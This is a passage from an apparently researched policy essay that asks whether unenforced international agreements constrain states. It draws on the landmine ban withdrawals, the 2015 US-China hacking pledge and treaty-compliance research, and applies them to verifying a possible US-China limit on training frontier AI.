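The five states faced loud criticism but suffered little for it. The UN secretary-general said he was "gravely concerned". At least 22 members, the group of African states and the International Committee of the Red Cross also objected. More than 80,000 people signed a petition, and 101 Nobel laureates warned of the growing danger to civilians. No government announced sanctions, a trade measure or a diplomatic downgrade. The countries best placed to penalize the five states were the other members of NATO and the European Union, which were then trying to strengthen them against Russia.

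### A suspension the convention does not allow

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Instead, on 18 July 2025, Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention, which according to a draft law would last until the end of the war. The justification in the draft was that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, because Ukraine had joined relying on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it.

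This legal argument is weak because the convention has no provision for suspension, and a ban that applies "under any circumstances" plainly covers wars, including wars that the other side started. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts have said Ukraine cannot suspend the convention. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) counts both the attempted suspension and Ukraine's use of mines as grave breaches.

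No penalty followed the earlier evidence of use in the Izium reports, which had been public since January 2023. In 2024 Ukraine received $252.4 million in foreign aid for clearing mines and helping their victims, a third of the world total, and was the largest recipient for the third year in a row. Withholding this money would have been perverse, since Ukrainian farmers would have suffered, and up to 132,000 square kilometers of the country may contain mines or unexploded ordnance.

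### Why most members complied

Most members gave up very little by keeping the promise. Sixty-seven of them never had a stockpile to destroy. Many of the countries with the clearest military plans for mines, such as India, Pakistan and the two Koreas, did not join. Members would have scrapped some of the 55 million destroyed mines even without the ban, as China, Russia and other countries outside it regularly do with old mines. These facts favor the selection argument.

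That explanation doesn't cover every state. Finland joined the convention in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, although it shares a border of about 1,300 kilometers with Russia and had long relied on mines for its defense. The convention was a deep commitment for Finland, which kept it for more than a decade without facing any organized penalty.

The only states that have left the landmine ban border Russia, where giving up mines had become riskier. In early 2025 eight members had a land border with Russia. Five have since left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended its membership. The two that remain are Norway, which criticized the departures, and Belarus, which is Russia's ally. Downs and his coauthors would expect this pattern, because in their view a treaty without enforcement holds only while the temptation to break it is small. But Norway stayed despite its border with Russia,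 so the threat alone did not determine which members left.

The managerial model explains the slow clearance, and the way the five states left partly supports it. They gave notice, waited six months and remained bound in the meantime, although they could have secretly built up stocks that no inspector would have found. Their governments apparently thought that breaking the treaty was worse than leaving it, even when no penalty was likely. The model explains Ukraine's conduct less well, because Ukraine understood the rule and was able to follow it. An official at a Ukrainian demining center told *Le Monde* that "[m]oral considerations have no place when defending oneself".

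### Is stigma a penalty?

Defenders of the penalty-coordination view could reply that members did face a penalty, in the form of disgrace. Stigma has some practical advantages over sanctions. A government loses no trade by condemning a violator, so it has less reason to leave the condemnation to others. Campaigners and journalists can do much of the condemning without any government's permission. A treaty helps them by forbidding the weapon, so that they need only show that somebody used it.

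Governments do act as if the label harms them. Cambodia denied laying mines instead of defending the practice, and Ukraine opened an investigation and kept reporting that it produced no mines. Iran says it stopped exporting mines in 1997, although one of its defense ministry's websites was advertising two types in August 2025.

However, a government's denial that it uses mines shows only that it wants to avoid disgrace. It may still lay them and lie, as Soviet leaders did about germ weapons. Stigma also works best on governments that care what their critics think, and it has had no visible effect on Myanmar's army. The five departing states did care, but they left despite the Nobel laureates' objections because a possible Russian attack worried them more than a few months of criticism.

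Stigma is also not quite a coordinated penalty, since disapproval can build up from many separate critics. It is better to treat stigma as another disadvantage of breaching an agreement, probably a small one, which the agreement can increase without organizing anyone.

### The price of leaving

A theory based on punishing breaches explains little about lawful withdrawal. The five states broke no rule by leaving, so other governments had no violation of the convention to punish. The five can now lay mines without breaching it.

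The earlier condition for deterrence can take this into account. Let E be what a state loses by leaving, including from bad publicity and the wait before it is free to act. A state that would gain G by escaping the limit stays and complies only if G is smaller than both E and the expected penalty for cheating. In the earlier illustration, the agreement raised the expected penalty to 24, which was enough to deter a leader who stood to gain 12 from cheating. If E is only 8, that leader will leave instead of cheating, and would do the same if the penalty for cheating were 100.

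Other states may still be better off if a state leaves a treaty than if it cheats, because withdrawal gives them warning. Russia knew months in advance that its neighbors might lay mines, and a country whose rival withdrew from an AI limit would at least know to prepare. The warning is less useful the further the departing state could get in secret during the notice period.

The convention's drafters barred withdrawal in wartime to make leaving harder at the worst moment. This may have encouraged the five to leave early, since a government that expects war and may want mines has to withdraw while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister acknowledged that the country was "not currently facing an immediate military threat". Ukraine had waited until it was at war, when the convention barred it from leaving.

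Another way to deter states from leaving an agreement is to give members something they lose when they go, such as the trading rights under the Montreal Protocol. The Mine Ban Convention offers little of this, and the five states gave up little more than their vote at its meetings. A state would lose just as little by leaving an agreement that only capped the computation used to train AI models, and if that agreement were only a political commitment, the state might not even have to give notice.

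## Can an uninspected promise bind a great power? The 2015 US-China hacking pledge

The American and Chinese promises on AI are closer in form to a US-China pledge on hacking than to the Mine Ban Convention. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The pledge was a political commitment between two countries, and neither could inspect the other. But it ruled out something the United States had accused China of doing for years, and the victims had some chance of noticing if it continued.

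### The threats before the pledge

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers. This was the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. In August the department charged a Chinese businessman over the theft of data on American military aircraft. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze hackers' property.

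By late summer newspapers were reporting that sanctions on Chinese companies were close. On 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). By then, according to Fortune (2015), American and Chinese officials had negotiated all night, and the administration had put the sanctions on hold to avoid spoiling Xi's visit.

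Only the United States, the injured party, made threats, and it made them before there was any agreement to enforce. If those threats are why Xi made the promise, they worked. But the agreement's first effect was to make a penalty less likely, because the United States held back its sanctions while it waited to see whether China would keep its word.

### What the presidents promised

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The pledge still allowed both to spy on each other's governments, and on companies for military purposes. Obama said that the United States already didn't hack for commercial gain, in which case the pledge didn't require it to change its behavior. If the American accusations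 were true, the pledge required China to make a large change.

The wording is clearer than any of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding, but it depends on intent, which is hard to prove. FireEye gives the example of stolen navigation technology, which could help either an army or a manufacturer. It says outsiders often can't tell which one the theft was meant to help unless they know where the data ended up. The word "knowingly" also allowed a government to say it hadn't known about a theft. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China.

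Xi also made the promise aloud, though in different words. The English version of his remarks covers all online theft of intellectual property and doesn't mention commercial advantage. The legal blog Lawfare pointed out that this version came from a simultaneous interpreter and may not match what Xi said in Chinese.

In place of inspections, the two governments set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The ministers would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. The Chayeses would have approved of these arrangements, but Obama did not rely on them alone. At the joint news conference, he said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", and that he had told Xi the United States would use sanctions against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively", according to the White House's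 *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

### Did the hacking fall?

Chinese hacking fell, at least in the part that FireEye could see. The company reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It found that they had broken into 262 networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them belonging to American organizations. More than 70 of these break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

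Reuters reported this decline as a sign that China "appears to be abiding by its September pledge", in a story Fortune ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But most of the decline came before the pledge. It began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The count was already below 30 in the months leading up to the agreement, according to McClatchy (2018).

Whether the pledge seems to have made a difference depends on how one extends the earlier trend. If the count was 70 in April 2014 and 30 in July 2015, a steady fall of the same number each month would have brought it to about 3 by May 2016. That is roughly what happened, so on this projection the pledge had no effect. If the count had instead kept falling by the same percentage each month, it would have been about 17, and something must have sped up the decline. These figures are rough, and the data don't favor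 either projection. FireEye did notice an extra dip just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

The count has other limits. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and it counted every kind of break-in, though the pledge covered only commercial theft. FireEye was also unsure how closely the Chinese government directed each group. But the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that it cut jobs that summer and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million.

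### Other reasons for the decline

FireEye credited American pressure, the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and Xi's reforms of the army, and did not treat the pledge as a turning point. Since 2012, Xi had been cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could include stealing secrets to sell to a company. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. If he already wanted to stop freelance theft, the pledge is a case of the selection problem, since he promised the Americans something he meant to do anyway. The reorganization may also have interrupted the hackers' work temporarily.

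The behavior of individual groups doesn't suggest that Beijing gave a general order to stop. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, continuing after the pledge was announced. Another seems to have stopped attacking American organizations after 2014 but kept breaking into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan. Fear of the United States in particular could explain that change, but it happened before the pledge.

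Finally, the hackers may have become harder to detect. APT10, a group that several governments later linked to China's Ministry of State Security, was breaking into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems. One such break-in can give hackers access to many clients' networks, so the count of break-ins can fall while the theft continues. British officials say this campaign had begun by 2016, and American officials say APT10 began attacking such companies in 2014, so some of it was under way when the first reports of Chinese compliance appeared. But FireEye found no coordinated change of methods among the groups it followed, so a shift to stealth probably explains only part of the decline.

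### When American officials decided that China had broken its word

In February 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Chinese hacking continued but at much lower volumes than before the pledge. A month later the US Trade Representative reported that China was still breaking into American companies' networks and stealing from them. Both can be true, because theft can fall sharply without stopping. But the pledge banned commercial theft altogether, so even a large reduction would leave China in breach.

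Other parts of the government were slower than the Trade Representative to accuse China of violating the agreement. In July 2018, after the Trade Representative had done so, the State Department would say only that it was "closely monitoring China's adherence", according to Inside Cybersecurity. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the limits of the deal. American officials had taken three years to reach something like a common view on whether there was a breach, even though the victims were American companies.

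### The accusation of December 2018

On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of APT10. They had allegedly hacked service providers' clients in at least a dozen countries, in industries from banking to mining. The deputy attorney general said the conduct broke China's 2015 promise (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). The secretaries of state and homeland security said only that they were "concerned" that it did (Pompeo and Nielsen, 2018, *Joint Statement*).

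At least nine other governments supported the accusation within about a day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) lists statements from Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Finland, Sweden and Denmark. Schwartz's *Canada joins U.S. and allies in condemning China for economic espionage* (2018) adds Canada and Germany.

A promise made only to the United States would have given these governments little to cite. But China had repeated it to others. Britain obtained its own version in 2015, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the rule that November. The members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, followed in 2016, and Australia and Canada made agreements with China in 2017. In December 2018 several governments therefore cited a promise that China had made to them:

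| Government | Promise it cited | Did it say that China had broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own of 2015, the G20's and APEC's | Yes, though two secretaries said only that they were concerned |
| Britain | Its own of 2015 and the G20's | Yes |
| New Zealand | APEC's | Yes |
| Australia | The G20's and its own of 2017 | Not directly; it called on China to keep them |
| Japan | The G20's | Not directly; it urged China to act responsibly |

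Britain publicly blamed part of the Chinese government for a hacking campaign for the first time, according to the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*. In *Cyber campaign attributed to China*, New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, the GCSB, called the campaign "counter to the commitment" that every APEC economy had made. The Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) used milder wording. Japan condemned APT10 but did not say that it worked for the Chinese state, The Japan Times (2018) reported. Canadian officials were "almost certain" which hackers were responsible but called them only "likely associated" with the Ministry of State Security, according to the Communications Security Establishment's *Canada and Allies Identify China as Responsible for Cyber-Compromise*. Canada's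 public safety minister also answered cautiously when a newspaper asked whether China had broken its agreement with Canada, according to IT World Canada's *Canada backs U.S., hackers 'likely' linked to China compromised service providers here*.

This is fairly good evidence that the text helped with attribution. Most of these governments also spy on other countries, and international law has no clear rule against spying. The pledge gave them a way to condemn Chinese hacking without condemning their own. The pledge probably wasn't essential, though, because a year earlier the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan had jointly blamed North Korea, which had made no such promise, for WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world.

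The accusation also came late. New Zealand learned of the campaign in early 2017, and Britain published advice on defending against it that April, about 20 months before either blamed China. China denied the accusation and said it had never supported the theft of trade secrets. Like Cambodia over landmines, it disputed the facts without challenging the rule.

### What the accusers did next

Zhu and Zhang were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The United States had also been expected to announce sanctions but did not. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, heard from several people that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had worried about harming trade talks with Beijing. None of the nine other governments announced a material penalty that week either.

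The European Union eventually imposed a coordinated penalty. In July 2020, 19 months after the accusation, it froze the assets of a Chinese company and two Chinese citizens, one of them Zhang, and barred the two men from entering the EU. It acted under general sanctions rules for cyberattacks that it had adopted in 2019, and it cited the economic harm from the hacking, not a broken promise. It did not sanction the Ministry of State Security.

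The heaviest measure that mentioned hacking came before the joint accusation, and the United States took it alone. In March 2018 President Trump ordered tariffs on Chinese goods, the first of them on imports worth about $50 billion a year. His memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) lists four findings about Chinese trade practices: pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules, state-backed purchases of American firms and, last, theft from computer networks. Trump had campaigned on tariffs against China, and the law he used does not require a broken agreement, so the tariffs probably would not have been much smaller without the pledge.

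### A wider group in 2021

On 19 July 2021 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO issued statements about Chinese hacking, mainly about an attack on Microsoft's email software that had exposed tens of thousands of servers. The group was wider than in 2018, but not everyone made the same accusation. The European Union said the attacks had come from Chinese territory, without blaming the government directly. Japan said China was "likely behind" APT40, another hacking group, and strongly supported the British and American statements, according to Arab News Japan (2021).

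The pledge mattered less this time. Britain asked China to reaffirm it, Australia told China to keep it, and the American deputy attorney general accused China of disregarding its commitments. But much of the anger was about the attack's recklessness in leaving victims' systems open to ordinary criminals, which the pledge didn't cover. The United States charged four Chinese citizens, but over a separate campaign, and none of the governments imposed sanctions that day.

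Governments evidently find it much easier to join a statement about China than a penalty. As in the chemical weapons cases, cost probably explains much of the difference, since a country that sanctions a Chinese ministry could lose exports. In terms of the earlier condition for deterrence, the pledge probably made a shared public attribution more likely, but did little to make it more likely that enough states would then join a costly penalty.

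The threat of American sanctions depended on what else Washington wanted from Beijing. In 2015 Obama held back sanctions before a summit and got the hacking pledge in return. In 2018 the Trump administration apparently held them back to protect trade talks, and China conceded nothing on hacking. In December 2025 the United States halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a huge spying campaign, reportedly to preserve a trade truce (Firstpost, *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency*, 2025).

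## Does an agreement make punishment more likely? Comparisons and survey experiments

Nobody can know how much Chinese hackers would have stolen without the 2015 pledge. Researchers deal with this problem by comparing many states, treaties or sanctions, or by asking large numbers of people about invented cases. These methods can show whether a pattern is general. But most of the studies concern money, trade, human rights or climate change rather than arms, and each tests only part of the penalty-coordination view.

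### Do states that sign behave differently?

One of the best-studied promises is in Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict everyday payments abroad, so that an importer who owes a foreign supplier dollars can get them. Members can't withdraw their acceptance, but they may wait as long as they like before giving it, so at any time some have made the promise and others haven't.

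Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared the two groups using data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, adjusting for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and swings in trade prices. Among countries that had restricted payments the year before, those that had not made the promise had an estimated 87 percent chance of restricting them again, compared with 69 percent for otherwise similar countries that had made it. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country's last restriction. It had almost vanished by the sixth year, when few countries in either group went back to restrictions.

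The IMF can cut off a violator's access to its loans but has seldom done so, partly because members who vote for a punishment may fear the same treatment later. Countries that were borrowing from the IMF actually restricted payments more than other countries did. Simmons thinks that investors and traders enforced the promise by taking their business elsewhere. If so, nobody organized the penalty, since each of them was only protecting its own money. Governments were also more likely to break the promise when their neighbors did, which Simmons attributes partly to the difficulty of punishing many violators at once.

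Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubted that accepting Article VIII had changed countries' behavior much. The IMF usually urges a member to accept it only after the member has removed its restrictions. Among countries that accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before acceptance. The treaty may therefore have constrained countries less than it screened for those that would have complied anyway.

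Comparing countries that signed a treaty with those that didn't can be misleading. Suppose that 60 countries favor open markets and restrict payments 10 percent of the time, while 40 others do so 80 percent of the time, and that signing changes nobody's behavior. If 50 of the first group and 5 of the second sign, the signatories will restrict payments 16 percent of the time and the rest 64 percent. The treaty would appear to reduce the rate by 48 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

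Adjusting for economic conditions doesn't remove this problem if governments differ in something important that nobody can measure, such as how strongly they believe in open markets. Von Stein's statistical model therefore estimates the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together. If governments that sign more readily than their economies would predict also restrict payments less than predicted, the model attributes this to the kind of government rather than the treaty. With this correction, signatories were 13 percent less likely to restrict payments in their first year without restrictions, and after that the promise had almost no effect. Von Stein calculated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the usual method found.

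Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that mean to comply and give them a reason to keep complying when circumstances change. Some governments may have removed their restrictions early because they were planning to sign, in which case part of what von Stein called selection was an effect of the treaty.

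Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without its correction for unmeasured selection. The estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points, still far below the original 27. Most of the disagreement therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. They then matched countries that had signed with countries that had not but had similar earlier restrictions, incomes, trade and other characteristics. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments, but the margin of error runs from 3.9 to 43.1. The method also assumes that the matched countries had no important unmeasured differences, which von Stein disputes.

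A real but short-lived effect seems more likely than none, since even von Stein found one in the first year. These results bear on the fourth step of the penalty-coordination view, whether the prospect of a penalty deters a government, but they can't show what, if anything, a government feared. The agreement was also verified, since the IMF regularly consults its members and publishes information about their restrictions.

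### Treaties with penalties and treaties without

In a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues examined 224 statistical studies of treaties among more than two countries. They converted the results to a common scale and combined the 82 higher-quality studies. Treaties on trade and finance mostly had their intended effects. As a group, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping and security had no measurable effect.

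Of the four features the team examined in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results, according to Poirier and Hoffman's policy summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Enforcement means provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. The other three features were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

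This evidence counts against the managerial model, which relies on transparency. It also weakens the case that inspections alone would make an AI agreement work. It fits the penalty-coordination view slightly better, because penalties do seem to matter, but negotiators had written these penalties into the treaty. An agreement that left other governments to improvise them would belong with the treaties that did worse.

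Oversight and transparency may still help despite this result. Negotiators may ask for more oversight where they expect more cheating, which would make oversight look useless even if it helped. Transparency may also work only in combination with a penalty. Enforcement, by contrast, could look more effective than it is, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they intend to keep.

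The review also has the weaknesses of the studies it covers. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an apparent increase in child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them. That may be true, but almost every country has joined this convention, which leaves very few non-members to compare with members.

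Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or from the date it took legal force. This looks encouraging for political commitments, and Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. Von Stein's work points to a less encouraging explanation. States often change their behavior shortly before they sign, so measuring from the signature attributes to the treaty a change that was already under way.

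Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to work better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. A treaty between only the United States and China would have the fewest possible parties, but the review excluded two-country treaties.

### What negotiators put in the text

Penalty clauses are fairly common, though much less so in security agreements. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) examines which agreements provide for punishment, using a random sample of 234 from the UN's treaty collection.

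| Subject | Agreements in the sample | Agreements with punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

Monitoring is more common than punishment. Roughly 60 percent of the agreements in the sample provide for some form of it, ranging from governments' reports on themselves to checks by an outside body. Only six agreements offer help to states that have trouble complying, which surprised Koremenos, because the managerial model treats help as one of the main remedies. (Governments may also give such help without a treaty provision, or under a separate agreement.)

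Even the 17 percent for security agreements is generous, because Koremenos counts a right to complain to the UN Security Council as a punishment provision. The Biological Weapons Convention qualifies on that basis, although no member ever used that right against the Soviet Union. So do the treaties that ban placing nuclear weapons on the seabed and altering the environment as a weapon. If all three are among the eight security agreements counted as having punishment provisions, the share falls to 11 percent without them.

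Koremenos argues that governments sometimes leave penalties out of agreements on purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains none, though the temptation to cheat is strong and the consequences could be terrible, while the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s describe penalties in great detail. Koremenos thinks the nuclear treaty's members understood that they might punish a violator but preferred to stay flexible about how. This is close to the penalty-coordination view, and it would mean that a lack of written penalties doesn't prove an agreement is weak.

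To look for such cases, Koremenos first predicts whether an agreement should include penalties, based on its members and the problem it addresses. If it should but doesn't, the penalties may be informal. But they could also be missing because the parties wanted penalties and failed to agree on them, or because a powerful member refused to expose itself to any. Koremenos therefore recommends case studies of the agreements for which the prediction is wrong. She pursued the subject in a chapter of *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

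Arms control agreements without any oversight are also common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how their members oversee compliance. In some, an independent body verifies compliance. In others, members report on themselves, or can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight.

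Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that governments accept verification only when they trust each other somewhat and feel very vulnerable, as they did around the end of the Cold War.

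Their analysis came out of a two-day research event. Counting new agreements can also mislead, because the Chemical Weapons Convention is only one agreement from the 1990s, but nearly every country belongs to it and its inspections continue. Governments had less reason to negotiate verified bans on chemical weapons or nuclear testing in the 2000s, since they had just done so. Even so, the figures suggest that an AI agreement with inspectors would go against the trend of the last 25 years toward agreements without them.

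Both sets of figures describe what negotiators provided for at the second step, finding out about a breach, and at the third, punishing it. They don't measure how well agreements work, and the chemical weapons cases show how far practice can fall short of the text. Koremenos's sample comes from agreements that governments registered with the UN, and it excludes any that are too vague for an observer to tell, even in principle, whether a state is complying. Most of what the United States and China have promised each other on AI would be left out because it is unregistered, too vague, or both.

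### Keeping a sanctions coalition together

Research on sanctions directly addresses the third step. Lisa Martin's book *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examined about a hundred cases of economic sanctions since 1945 to find out when other governments join the one leading them. They cooperated more when an international institution had called for the sanctions. They also cooperated more when the leading government accepted high costs itself, which Martin interprets as a sign that it would not abandon its partners later.

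Institutions can help because their members have other business with each other. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the European Community banned imports from Argentina at Britain's request. Martin argues that Britain could win support by linking the sanctions to other bargains inside the Community. Italy and Ireland dropped out of the ban in May, but Britain probably could not have got as much support from nine countries with no such ties.

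It is hard to tell how much of this pattern the institution caused. An organization is more likely to call for sanctions when most of its members already favor them, so some of those governments would have joined anyway. The same doubt applies to the sanctions on Libya and South Africa.

Earlier statistical work had found that sanctions succeeded less often when more countries cooperated. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Daniel Drezner examined two possible explanations for this surprising result. One was that large coalitions bargain badly. The other was that they fall apart, because each member is tempted to reopen trade while the others keep up the pressure, and the target knows this and waits. Drezner's results favored the second. Coalitions without the backing of an international organization tended to backslide, while those with it held together better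 and got more from the target.

Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan re-examined the puzzle with a newer, larger set of cases in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009). They found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, contrary to the earlier studies. Their data included threats that governments never carried out. Without these, the record would miss sanctions that worked as threats. The idea that wide coalitions do worse may therefore have come largely from the choice of cases. Drezner's explanation of how coalitions fail is still plausible, but the evidence for the pattern it was meant to explain is now weaker.

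The main difficulty for the penalty-coordination view is that "institution" in this research means an organization that meets, votes and can keep pressing its members, not a text. The statements on AI that the United States and China issued in 2026 created no such organization, and both countries can veto sanctions in the Security Council. A coalition formed to punish either of them for a breach would probably resemble the unsupported ones that Drezner found fragile, unless it could use NATO, the European Union or another existing body. These studies also don't separate targets that had broken an agreement from targets that had merely done something other governments disliked, so they can show what holds a coalition together but not whether a broken promise brings more countries into it.

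### Would voters punish their own government?

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing who hears about an agreement. Everyone reads about the same policy, but only some respondents also learn that it would violate an agreement. If they like the policy less than the others do, the difference must be due to that information or to chance.

Michael Tomz used this method in 2008 work described in Simmons's review of the field, *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010). People were much more likely to oppose a policy if they had read that it violated international law. Legal agreements also raised their expectations that a country would comply. Simmons warns that opinions in a survey do not easily turn into pressure at an election. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and most will never hear of a breach unless a newspaper or an opposition politician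 publicizes it.

Stephen Chaudoin found a further limit in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), an experiment with Americans about trade barriers. People who already had strong views on trade reacted little to the news that a policy would break an agreement, while those without strong views reacted more. This makes sense, since someone whose job depends on a tariff is unlikely to give up that tariff for a treaty. The result also suggests that an agreement may influence voters more on a subject such as training computation, where few have settled opinions, if they notice the breach at all.

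Dustin Tingley and Tomz later studied the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure rather than formal penalties. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), they told some Americans that foreign countries had criticized the United States over its climate promises. The criticism increased support for complying. It worked better when the country had kept part of its promise than when it had done nothing. The government could weaken the effect by defending its record. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, though Democrats responded to it more than Republicans did.

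These experiments support a different mechanism from the one in the penalty-coordination view. A government's own citizens punish it, and other countries only have to complain. Complaining is easy, so free riding is less of a problem. But this mechanism depends on citizens being able to replace their leaders or at least embarrass them, and the experiments surveyed Americans. A limit on frontier AI that worked this way might restrain the United States more than China.

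### Would they support punishing another country?

An earlier article by Tingley and Tomz, *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), is more relevant to the question. They studied public opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. Few people wanted their own country to respond to foreign pollution by polluting more itself. Many more supported punishing polluters with economic sanctions or by shaming them in international meetings, and this support was greater when the polluter was violating a treaty.

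This is some of the most direct evidence that an agreement can make penalties easier to organize. The pollution is equally harmful with or without a treaty, so the additional support seems to come from the broken promise. The evidence also fits Hathaway and Shapiro's account of outcasting, in which states answer a breach by withholding some other benefit rather than repeating the harm.

This result is still far from showing that governments would coordinate a penalty. Survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a sanction, whereas governments in the chemical weapons and hacking cases became much less willing to act when they had more to lose. Foreign ministries also consider alliances and exports, which respondents can ignore. Even if majorities in several countries support sanctions, their governments may not act together, since each can hope that the others will do it.

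The experiment also makes attribution easier than it usually is, because the researcher tells respondents that the country is violating a treaty. Real governments hear an accusation and then a denial, as they did over Salisbury and the Chinese hacking. Tingley and Tomz later found that a government can blunt criticism by responding to it, which suggests that such denials would also reduce support for penalties.

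### The missing tests

No study here measures whether leaders kept a promise because they expected other states to punish them together for breaking it. Simmons's comparison comes closest, but the likely punishers there were investors. A better test would compare many similar acts, only some of which broke an agreement, and count how many governments not harmed by each act penalized the state responsible. Even that would show only what governments did after a breach, not what the violator had feared beforehand.

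None of these studies tests the second step, in which other states learn of the breach. Simmons and von Stein could count restrictions on payments because the IMF published them. Collections of sanctions cases include only conduct that some government had already noticed, and researchers running survey experiments tell participants about the violation. An undiscovered breach would either be recorded as compliance in these data or be missing from them.

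## Would a breach of a frontier-AI limit come to light?

How likely other states are to discover a breach depends on what the violator promised. A training-compute limit restricts how a country builds AI. A use ban restricts what the country does with AI once it is built, for example by forbidding attacks that no human approved. An incident-reporting duty requires a government to tell others when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. The United States and China have come close to a use ban with the Shenzhen understanding and to a reporting duty with their incident channel, but they have not agreed to limit training.

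### Who is the victim of a secret training run?

*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) argues that who monitors an agreement depends on who gets hurt when a state breaks it. Victims can report a breach with little effort if they feel the harm and can tell who caused it. Whether their complaint goes further depends on whether their own government wants to take it up.

In trade, both conditions usually hold. An exporter that runs into an illegal import barrier knows which country put it there, and its own government is often glad to complain, so the WTO can rely on companies to detect most breaches. A political prisoner also knows who is responsible, but the prisoner's own government is the one at fault, so campaigners have to publicize the abuse abroad. When Japan sent its second report to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1987, twelve Japanese groups got copies and published counterreports.

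With nuclear weapons, the victims are other governments. They badly want to know about a secret program, but they feel no effects while someone builds a bomb. South Africa, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, kept its nuclear weapons work out of public view for about twenty years. Dai thinks the treaty's members pay an international agency to inspect nuclear sites because they have a strong motive to detect violations but little ability to do so themselves.

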